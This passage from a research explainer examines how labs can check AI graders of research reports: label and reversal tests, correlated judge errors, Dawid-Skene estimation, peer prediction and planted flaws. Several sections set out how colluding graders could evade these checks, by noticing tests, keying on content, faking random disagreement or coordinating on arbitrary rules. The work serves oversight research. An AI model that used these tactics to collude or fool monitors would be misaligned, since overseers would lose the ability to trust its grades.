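The author check works best when only one line of the prompt changes. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) tests the effect of an author's reputation by adding or omitting a line that describes the author and keeping the rest of the prompt byte-for-byte identical.

Leysen and colleagues ran a similar test on the section in which ICLR authors must state how they used AI. They replaced only the body of that section in 150 submissions, fitting each new statement into the old space so that nothing else on the page moved. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions assigned to them, twice each. Their ratings did not change significantly when the statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research, but every reviewer gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done all the work, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Three of the six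 also gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step.

A small average penalty can change many decisions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took only 0.19 points off for the agent statement. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which Sonnet alone picked the best 27.4% of papers, then switched one accepted paper at a time to that statement. Sonnet's rejection rate for these papers was 18 percentage points higher than when it reviewed them again unchanged (95% interval 7 to 33). Sonnet changed its rating on only 6% of unaltered papers, one of the lowest rates among the six reviewers.

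Other labels matter more for collusion. Leysen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chae and colleagues (2026) in which AI judges rated research proposals differently depending on whether the label named the judge itself or a different model as the author. They also describe one by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) in which judges preferred answers labelled as the work of an expert or a human, but didn't mention the label in their written justifications. Reading a grader's reasons may therefore not reveal this kind of bias.

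Whether a changed grade is an error depends on what the grade is meant to predict. The author's name has no bearing on whether an argument contains a fatal flaw, but it may be fair evidence about whether a result will replicate, if some authors' results have held up better than others'.

Deleting the name may also fail to hide the author. Guo showed Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers from the previous year's conference, and it named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. It recognised only 2 of 30 newer submissions, so the problem is smaller for unpublished reports, but a grader might still recognise the style of a model like itself.

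The last check is to reverse a report's finding. Suppose a report finds that a model behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching. The lab writes a second version with the same question, number of trials and analysis, but in which the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching. The lab must also change the abstract, tables and discussion to match. A grader that judges the method should give both versions the same grade.

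The request should cover only the method, because an overall grade could reasonably depend on the conclusion. A surprising result is a fair reason to suspect a mistake. And an experiment large enough to reveal a big difference may be too small to rule out a modest one, so the two conclusions don't always deserve equal confidence.

Suppose a lab does this with 40 reports, and the grade changes on 18 of them. In 17 cases only the reassuring version passes, and in one case only the alarming version does. If the changes were due to chance, both directions would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (18 + 1) / 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 7,000. The lab can therefore be confident that the grader favours reassuring conclusions, though it would still have to find out why.

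### A wrong grader can pass every check

A grader that gives every report a 7 and calls every comparison between two papers a tie would pass all eight checks, but it would be useless. Its score would stay the same when someone repeats the request, translates the report or reverses the result, and its ties would never contradict its scores or produce a cycle.

This is easy to see from the spread of its scores, but real graders come close to doing the same. When Guo gave the two GPT models the full text of 22 papers, with references and appendices, Astra repeated its earlier rating for every paper and Sol did for all but one. On papers with known decisions, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than guessing, at 0.49 for Sol and 0.51 for Astra. Their percentiles did better, at 0.66 for Sol and 0.72 for Astra, so the models had picked up some differences between the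 papers that their ratings didn't reflect.

A fixed but wrong rule about content is harder to spot. Suppose a grader passes any report with at least three experiments. None of the eight checks changes the number of experiments, so none of them changes the grade. A check can reveal only that a grader depends on something the check altered. Fluri and colleagues found possible signs of this problem when they asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions. When they made a suspect's record worse, the model switched from denying bail to granting it in only 78 of 1,560 cases, making it far more consistent than it was when forecasting future events. They attributed this to the small number of facts about each suspect, which made simple rules easy to apply. Such rules could be legally wrong and still produce consistent decisions.

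*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a model can score answers almost identically each time and still be inaccurate. Two small models that run on a local computer scored 300 answers three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. Qwen2.5-7B was less stable, at 92.3%, and somewhat more accurate, at 0.340. Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations, because the nine people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. The exact figures are weak evidence about today's graders, because the two models were small and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

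*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report from August 2026, is a closer case to research grading. It used Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques of conceptual arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The method asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, then averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This involves no random sampling, so the model would almost certainly pass a check that repeats the same question.

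The model's rating of a critique also barely changed when the critique was reworded. It usually stayed similar when the critique was translated into Mandarin, though ratings of translations were noisier. But the ratings were often badly wrong. In one test set, a human expert had rated 58 AI-written critiques 0.1 or less out of 1. The model gave them 0.72 on average and rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher. It also gave ratings that high to 10% of 42 human-written critiques that the expert had rated equally low.

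The authors then trained the model on other critiques that the expert had rated. Afterwards, it rated none of those 100 poor critiques 0.9 or higher. Its ratings were about as steady under paraphrase as before, so the paraphrase check couldn't distinguish the bad grader from the better one, though comparison with the expert's ratings could.

Perhaps the untrained model rewarded fluent, confident writing, and the rewrites were just as fluent and confident. The authors point out that superficial cues can survive a paraphrase. They also used AI judges to filter the model-written critiques when they built the collection, and this filtering may have favoured critiques that AI judges overrate. The gap between 29% and 10% is therefore weak evidence that the model preferred machine writing as such.

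If a lab trains or instructs a grader to pass a particular check, passing it becomes weaker evidence about the grader's other behavior. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4's forecasts, where the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. When they told the model to work out the opposite question before answering, serious violations of this rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious disagreements between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

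### Collusion that depends on a cue, and collusion that depends on content

A consistency check can expose favouritism if it removes the trigger. Suppose a grader passes flawed reports whenever the author line names a model from its own family. Deleting that line will turn many of those passes into fails. If the trigger is an unusual phrase that the author model plants in the text, a paraphrase by an unrelated model will probably remove it.

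Such a failure doesn't prove collusion, because a grader can learn a preference for certain labels from its training data, without any goal behind it. The bias that Leysen and colleagues measured was against AI authors, whereas a grader trying to help other models would favor them.

Most of these checks miss favouritism that depends on a report's content. The colluding grader in the earlier example passed all 30 flawed reports about models like itself. It could recognise them by their subject, which stays the same when a report is unsigned, paraphrased or translated. The grader would pass all 30 again each time, and the lab would record perfect consistency. Reversing the results would catch the grader if it passed only reports with reassuring conclusions. But the reversal leaves the method unchanged, so it would not catch a grader that tried to get a flawed safety test adopted by passing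 every report that used it, whatever the result.

A grader that detects the test can also behave well until the test ends. Two nearly identical reports in one session would reveal the test, and a single clumsy edit might too. Leysen and colleagues changed only one section of each paper, and in a few cases the AI reviewers detected that the change conflicted with statements about AI use elsewhere in the paper.

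The more often a colluding grader would notice the test, the weaker the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a lab puts the chance that its grader favours its own family of models at 10%. Suppose also that an honest grader would get a clean result on the author check 95% of the time, and a colluding grader that didn't notice the test would get one 10% of the time. If a colluding grader would never notice, a clean result lowers the lab's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If it would notice half the time, and then grade honestly, the estimate falls only to about 6%. If it would always notice, the estimate stays at 10%.

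Labs can make the test harder to notice by mixing altered reports into ordinary work, sending each version to a separate session, and making only edits that a real author might make. A failed check is informative even if these measures don't hide the test, because a colluding grader that noticed the test would have a strong reason to pass it.

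## Compare several graders

A lab with several graders can check them against one another. Suppose three graders pass or fail the same 1,000 reports. The lab can count how often each pair of graders agrees without knowing which verdicts are right. If the graders make their mistakes independently, the lab can use those counts to estimate how accurate each grader is.

In the simplest case, half the reports are sound, and each grader is equally likely to misgrade a sound report and a flawed one. Let a₁ be the accuracy of grader 1, and so on. Graders 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

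c₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The algebra is easier with each grader's edge over guessing, e = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect grader. The equation then becomes

2c₁₂ − 1 = e₁e₂

The other two pairs give e₁e₃ and e₂e₃ in the same way. Multiplying the two equations that contain e₁ and dividing by the third leaves only e₁:

e₁² = (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₁₃ − 1) / (2c₂₃ − 1)

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of reports, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so e₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and grader 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3.

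The square root doesn't show whether an edge is positive or negative, so three good graders look the same as three graders that are wrong as often as the good ones are right. The lab has to assume that its graders beat guessing. Weak graders are also hard to measure. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which uses this formula to combine unreliable labels, proves a limit on the estimation error that is proportional to 1/e⁵, where e is the smallest edge, so halving that edge raises the limit 32-fold.

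The standard method, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, doesn't need the simplifying assumptions. It gives each grader separate rates of false passes and false fails, and works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each report as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates against those verdicts.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each report is sound, giving more weight to better graders.
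4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's model still assumes that graders err independently among reports with the same true verdict. Among flawed reports, for example, one grader's pass must not make another's more or less likely. Step 3 depends on this assumption. Suppose a grader passes 90% of sound reports and 20% of flawed ones. Its pass multiplies the odds that a report is sound by 4.5. If a second grader with the same record also passes the report, the model multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, to about 20 times their original value. But if the second grader always makes the same mistakes as the first, its pass adds no information, and the odds should stay at 4.5 times their original value.

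Other methods make the same assumption. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) estimates classifiers' accuracies from how their answers vary together, and its proof requires independence.

### Three graders that follow one rule

Suppose each pair of graders agrees on 90% of reports. Then 2c − 1 is 0.8 for every pair, so each grader's edge is √0.8, or about 0.89, and its estimated accuracy is about 95%.

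Now suppose that all three follow one rule, such as passing any report with at least three experiments. The rule gives the right verdict 75% of the time, and each grader departs from it at random in 5.3% of cases. Two graders agree when both follow the rule or both depart from it, which happens in 0.947² + 0.053², or 90%, of cases. That is exactly what the lab observed. But a grader is right only if it follows the rule where the rule is right, or departs from it where the rule is wrong:

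0.75 × 0.947 + 0.25 × 0.053 = 0.72

True accuracy is therefore about 72%. The 95% is a correct estimate of how often each grader follows the rule. If the rule passes half the reports, these graders' verdicts have the same statistical pattern as those of three independent graders that are 95% accurate. Grading more reports would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 72%.

Voting doesn't help much either. A majority vote cancels most of the graders' random departures from the rule, but this raises accuracy only to about 75%, the accuracy of the rule. When all three graders agree, they are wrong a quarter of the time, whereas three independent graders with 95% accuracy would be wrong in only about one unanimous verdict in 5,700.

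With a fourth grader, you can partly test whether the graders are independent, because four edges then have to account for six agreement rates. For example, (2c₁₂ − 1)(2c₃₄ − 1) should equal (2c₁₃ − 1)(2c₂₄ − 1). The two sides will differ if two of the graders share mistakes that the others don't make. But if all four follow the same rule, they will pass the test even though they aren't independent.

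### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but errors that most models share for this reason still violate the assumption that graders err independently.

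Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after accounting for whether the models had the same developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and used a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Both studies used models that are now old, so the results can't show whether the trend has continued.

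Mistakes that a single grader shares with the author model also affect its grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct wherever the first model had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models and found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, beyond any favouritism towards their own model family. After they controlled for the models' accuracy, marks still correlated with the similarity of mistakes, at 0.35 to 0.65.

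Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what these shared mistakes do to a panel. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

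k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

However many judges with the same average correlation the panel adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, though it beat the vote by 0.8 points on another of the four tests. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

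Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. They were worth 2.0 on a separate test with fixed correct answers. Item difficulty also explains little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06.

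None of these tasks is research grading. The closest evidence comes from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, who had 105 researchers compare pairs of literature reviews written by people and AI systems, on topics the researchers knew. Two AI judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared reviews too. The agreement rates were:

| Quality compared | Two AI judges | AI judge and experts | Two experts |
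|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 78% | 59% | 83% |
| Support for claims | 75% | 55% | 56% |
| Structure | 75% | 60% | 64% |
| Research suggestions | 74% | 62% | 56% |
| Overall usefulness | 75% | 61% | 86% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the AI judges agree because they share preferences, not because they are reliable. The evidence is weak for support and research suggestions, since the experts hardly agreed with one another, but much stronger for overall usefulness. If the two AI judges were equally accurate and made errors independently, their 75% agreement would imply that each was right about 85% of the time, but the Qwen judge matched the experts only 61% of the time.

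The scoring explains part of that gap. When experts called a pair a tie or rejected both reviews, the AI judge got half a point whatever it chose. But if the judge were right on 85% of the other pairs, about 70% of the experts' verdicts would have to be ties or double rejections to bring its score down to 61%. The experts also ranked the human-written reviews first out of ten sources for overall usefulness, while the Qwen judge ranked them eighth.

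### Repeating a conclusion with another company's model

A common precaution is to repeat a result with a judge from a different company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how much this helps. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose between the same answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, they say for practical reasons.

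Changing the judge changed the ranking. There were nine AI systems to rank, which makes 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 of those pairs in the same order as the human votes did, while GPT-6 Luna managed only 21, where guessing would average 18. (Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its result.)

Han and Kim then looked at the 23 pairs of systems for which human voters had a statistically clear preference. The results for the three cheaper judges were:

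| Judge or judges | Clear conclusions | Matched the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agreeing | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agreeing | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agreeing | 8 | 7 |

Adding a second judge removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left 15 of the 23 comparisons without an answer. Repeating the test added nothing for Haiku and Flash-Lite because both made the same single mistake. Someone without the human votes couldn't tell these situations apart. Checking a conclusion with another company's model can expose a bad judge, but agreement doesn't show that the conclusion is right.

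The three cheaper judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The gap may reflect shared bias, but Han and Kim point out that each comparison had only one voter, and sensible judges will all disagree with an eccentric vote. A rough calculation suggests that such votes could account for the whole gap. If one vote in four goes against what most readers would prefer, and each judge independently departs from the majority view in about 15% of cases, all three would disagree with the vote about 15% of the time. The result is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than Kohli's, which used a hundred people per item.

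The test itself was cheap. All the judging cost about $157, though the texts were much shorter than research reports.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction scores each answer by how much it helps someone predict other answers to the same question. It aims to reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to AI models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, using three roles. The source is the model being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a separate model that makes the predictions. The expert can be a small model because it doesn't have to judge who is right.

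1. The expert estimates how probable the target's answer is without seeing the source's answer.
2. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
3. The source's score is the change in the logarithm of the probability:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

4. The process repeats with each model as source and as target, and with each expert if there are several. A model's final score is its average as a source.

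Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 20%. If the source's answer raises this to 60%, the source scores log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.58. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −1. If it leaves the probability at 20%, the source scores 0.

The main theorem assumes that the models and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of honest answers is. Under that assumption, no model can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. A second theorem proves an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough models and experts drawn from the same population.

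The theorem allows ties. For example, if every grader swapped pass and fail, and the expert knew about the swap, their grades would predict one another exactly as well as before.

Qiu and colleagues also say that their theorems do not cover collusion. The theorems let a model report its own answer or change it by some rule, but they don't let several models coordinate on something else. Coordination can pay better than honesty. Take honest graders that each pass half the reports and agree with one another 90% of the time. An expert that knows this raises its probability for the target's grade from 50% to 90% when the two agree and lowers it to 10% when they don't, so the average score is

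0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53

Now suppose the graders agree to pass every report whose title has an even number of letters. If half the titles do, each grade predicts the others perfectly, and the average score is log₂(1/0.5), or 1. The colluding graders score almost twice as high as the honest ones, even though their grades have nothing to do with the research.

The experiments mostly tested models that lied separately. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model (parameters are its adjustable numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which they computed using an expert with only 135 million parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewarding the model based on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts.

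Small experts also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small expert can't solve the problem itself and so depends more on the source's answer, which means a misleading answer lowers the source's score more.

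In tests that paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive copy, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models used. Peer-prediction scores tracked accuracy well in science and mathematics, with a correlation of 0.66, but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), which is discouraging for conceptual research. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, so even this method works best when some answers are known.

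An appendix gives first results on groups of deceptive models. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, and one, two or three of them had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher than a single deceptive copy, but lower than two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher against two deceptive copies, and the results were mixed against three. The deceptive copies were not working together to raise their scores, and a group that did so could probably do better.

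### Asking whether two reviews describe the same paper

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler question. They show an AI model two responses and ask whether both came from the same source, such as the same paper. Some pairs do, and others are shuffled. The score is

share of real pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs rejected − 1

If the model recognises 80% of real pairs and rejects 70% of shuffled ones, the score is 0.5. Guessing scores 0. The method assumes that careful reviewers of the same paper will mention the same specific things, while a vague or invented review will be hard to match with another. A reviewer acting alone can't raise the true amount of shared information by distorting its findings, because distortion can only remove information.

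Across nine translation and summarising tasks, the method scored 0.70 to 0.77 at distinguishing pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one bad response, where 0.5 is guessing. On reviews of ICLR papers, it scored only 0.54, but averaging over many papers separated faithful reviewers from bad ones more clearly. An ordinary AI judge that saw the reviews without the papers did worse, preferring the bad reviewers on average. The method may therefore help a lab choose a grader, but it is little help in checking any one grade.

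The guarantee assumes that reviewers have no shared source of randomness, so it doesn't cover reviewers who secretly agree on what to write. Robertson and Koyejo also didn't test reviewers that deliberately add shared details. Two colluding graders could quote the same obscure sentence from a flawed report and both pass it. Their reviews would be easy to match, but both grades would be wrong. A later framework, from *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), covers a wider family of such scores, but its protection against manipulation is approximate and depends on how accurately the shared information can be estimated.

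### What disagreement proves

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. Two graders that disagree can't both be right, whether or not they tend to make the same mistakes, just as a single grader that changes its verdict can't have been right both times. If two graders disagree on 30 of 100 reports, at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. If the lab requires 90% accuracy from both, it knows that at least one has failed.

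Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this into a general alarm. A program checks, for every possible make-up of the answer key, such as 60 sound reports and 40 flawed ones, whether all the graders could meet the required accuracy. The alarm sounds if they couldn't under any of them. It can't give a false alarm as long as each report has a correct verdict, but it doesn't identify the grader at fault.

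The paper's worked example is wrong, though. GPT-4 and a panel of people compared 25 pairs of AI answers, picking the first, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that at least one of them must have been right at most half the time on some type of verdict. But if the panel's verdicts were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 wins for the first answer, 10 of 18 wins for the second and all 3 ties. Both would be above 50% on every type, so the alarm shouldn't go off.

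The two disagreed on 9 of the 25 pairs, which proves that one of them made at least five mistakes and was at most 80% accurate. Measured against the votes of other human experts, they were right on only 14 and 15 pairs. The 80% limit was far above their real accuracy because they often made the same mistake. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), states more generally that complete agreement is compatible with any level of accuracy, so the alarm can't detect mistakes that all the graders share.

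### Why coordinated graders look accurate

All these methods look for something that several graders' answers have in common. Graders could agree because they judge the reports correctly, but also because they share a bias, a superficial rule or a secret plan, and their answers don't show which.

In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 sensitive reports are flawed. Three colluding graders pass all 50. An honest grader passes 18 of the 20 sound reports and 6 of the 30 flawed ones. It fails the other 26, and is right about 24 of them. A majority vote passes all 50. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the majority, so it would count the honest grader's 26 fails as mistakes. If the colluding graders are accurate on the other 950 reports, they also have good records going into the vote on the sensitive ones.

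Perfect agreement on one subject might look suspicious, so the colluding graders could add some random disagreement, like the 5.3% of departures in the example of the shared rule. They could then look like independent graders making ordinary mistakes.

### What a grader of different origin can repair

The obvious remedy, adding a grader that doesn't share the others' training or aims, can fail. In the earlier example, three graders follow one rule and are 72% accurate. The lab now adds a fourth that is 85% accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the rule. It agrees with each of the others on about 66% of reports. From these figures, the agreement formula still estimates the original three's accuracy at 95%, and it estimates the fourth's at 67.5%. The formula therefore ranks the best grader last, and the test for four graders doesn't detect the error.

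Adding a fifth grader like the fourth lets the lab tell that some of the graders share mistakes. If the first three were 95% accurate and all five erred independently, the fourth and fifth would agree with each other on only 56% of reports, but they agree on about 75%. If the lab then applies the formula to the fourth, the fifth and one of the first three, it correctly estimates their accuracies as 85%, 85% and 72%, respectively.

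But the lab can't tell from the agreement rates alone whether these answers are right. The same rates would appear if the original three were 95% accurate and the newcomers were following a bad rule of their own. To find out which is true, people have to read some of the disputed reports. If an expert read 20 reports on which a newcomer and one of the original graders disagreed, the newcomer would be right on about 14 if the lab's answers are correct, and on about 2 if the newcomers are following a bad rule. The expert would still miss the reports that both graders got wrong, which are about 4% of the total in the first case.

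Choosing graders from different companies also doesn't ensure that their mistakes are unrelated. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven model families was worth only 1.9 independent votes. People were more independent, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by a rougher estimate.

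Adding a grader helps against collusion only if the new grader doesn't collude too. A model from another company might still have the same aim and recognise the same cue. A trusted model is less likely to collude. If it disagrees with a grade, that is a good reason to look at the report, but its agreement on difficult work is only weak evidence that the grade is right.

If the lab suspects that graders share a particular rule, it can test for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, study paid human workers who secretly copy answers from AI models. They collect some AI answers, then measure how much the workers still agree after accounting for those answers. A lab could use the same method to test for a rule such as passing long reports. If the graders' agreement disappears after accounting for length, it came from the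 rule. But the lab has to guess the rule first, and colluding graders would have good reason to choose one that is hard to guess.

Collecting a few trusted verdicts may work better than refining how graders are compared with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied student grading, where a teaching assistant can check some of the work. The simplest scheme compares a grader with the assistant on a random share of the work and gives the full reward on everything else. They proved that this scheme gives stronger incentives for honesty than a large class of peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer trusted checks.

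## Include work whose faults or results are already known

A lab can also check a grader by slipping in work whose right answer it already knows. There are three main sources:

- **Sound papers with an added flaw.** The grader should pass the original and fail the altered copy.
- **Recent experiments.** The grader should predict which of two methods worked better, using only experiments that finished after its training data ended.
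- **Withheld research.** The grader should predict the outcome of a study that its authors never published, or find the fault that made them abandon it.

### Put a flaw into a sound paper

To build an item of the first kind, the lab:

1. chooses recent papers that specialists consider sound;
2. picks a claim that each paper depends on and edits the text so that the claim no longer holds;
3. has someone who knows the field confirm that the edit created a real error, and that a reader could find it from the paper alone;
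4. makes another copy with only harmless edits, such as changes to spelling or layout;
5. sends the grader the original and both copies in separate sessions.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this to make 713 flawed copies of machine-learning papers. One AI model listed a paper's main claims and wrote an error to undermine each. A fresh copy of the same model then looked for the errors, and *FLAWS* discarded any that it found. Only 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote survived all the filters. People checked 118 of the inserted errors and judged 110 to be real.

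Step 3 matters because missing an error should count against a grader only if the error could have been found. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, kept errors findable by leaving the contradicting evidence in place. For example, if an edit changed a number in the abstract, the correct number stayed in the results.

The papers have to be recent because a model that has memorized the original could spot the edit without understanding it. Choosing papers published after the model's training cut-off date isn't a complete safeguard, since developers don't guarantee that later rounds of training left out newer papers. The lab can check more directly by showing the grader a paper's title and method and asking for the results. If the grader gives the correct figures, the lab should drop that paper.

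The unaltered original shows whether the grader failed a paper because of the added flaw or would have failed it anyway. Suppose a lab does this with 100 reports and gets these grades:

| | Flawed copy failed | Flawed copy passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original passed | 50 | 30 |
| Original failed | 18 | 2 |

The grader failed 68 of the flawed copies, but also 20 of the originals. If it failed 21 of the copies with harmless edits, the flaws raised its failure rate by 68 − 21 = 47 percentage points. A grader that failed everything would score zero on this measure, even though it would catch every flaw.

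Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used both controls on AI and language-processing papers. Their edits broke the link between a paper's results and its conclusions, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. They then compared the reviews on score, tone and how much they discussed soundness. The broken logic had no significant effect on the reviews. The reviewers were 2025 systems, so the result may not hold for newer ones, but few later benchmarks test for the same effect. Most give a reviewer credit for mentioning an error, whether or not it lowers the paper's grade.

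### How many errors current reviewers find

In May 2025, AI reviewers were poor at finding errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 real errors in 83 published papers. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and 32 had led to retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error.

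Models also struggled to find errors inserted into papers. Xi and colleagues let each model name up to ten suspect passages per paper, and the best model, GPT-5, included the right passage 39.1% of the time. Its first choice was right 9% of the time.

By 2026 the best systems were finding most inserted errors:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. The best system, which ran GPT-5.5 through a paper passage by passage, found 71.6%. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%.
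- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, at a cost of about 30 cents a paper.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 papers from astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems found 70.6% and 81.1% respectively.

Natural errors have also become easier to find. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues tested Google's reviewing system on the 29 proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The system found 89.7% of them, while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it uses, found 55.2%.

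Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with SPOT's original 21.1%, which overstates the progress. The 21.1% covers every type of error, including duplicated images, which o3 never found. On proof errors alone, o3 had already found 62.6% within four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also accepted any equivalent description of an error, whereas SPOT's marking was stricter. The errors had been public for some time, so Gemini's training data may have included some of the retraction notices, and Google's system could also search the web.

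| Test | Errors | Best detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 natural | 21% | 94% of reported problems matched no known error |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 inserted | 39% in ten guesses | Not measured |
| Alharbi | 145 inserted | 25% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Inserted in 24 papers | 72% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 inserted | 71% | Not measured |
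| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural proof errors | 90% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 inserted | 71% and 81% | 3% and 13% of reported problems |

Alharbi's low figure comes from two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which would probably do better than the models in the table.

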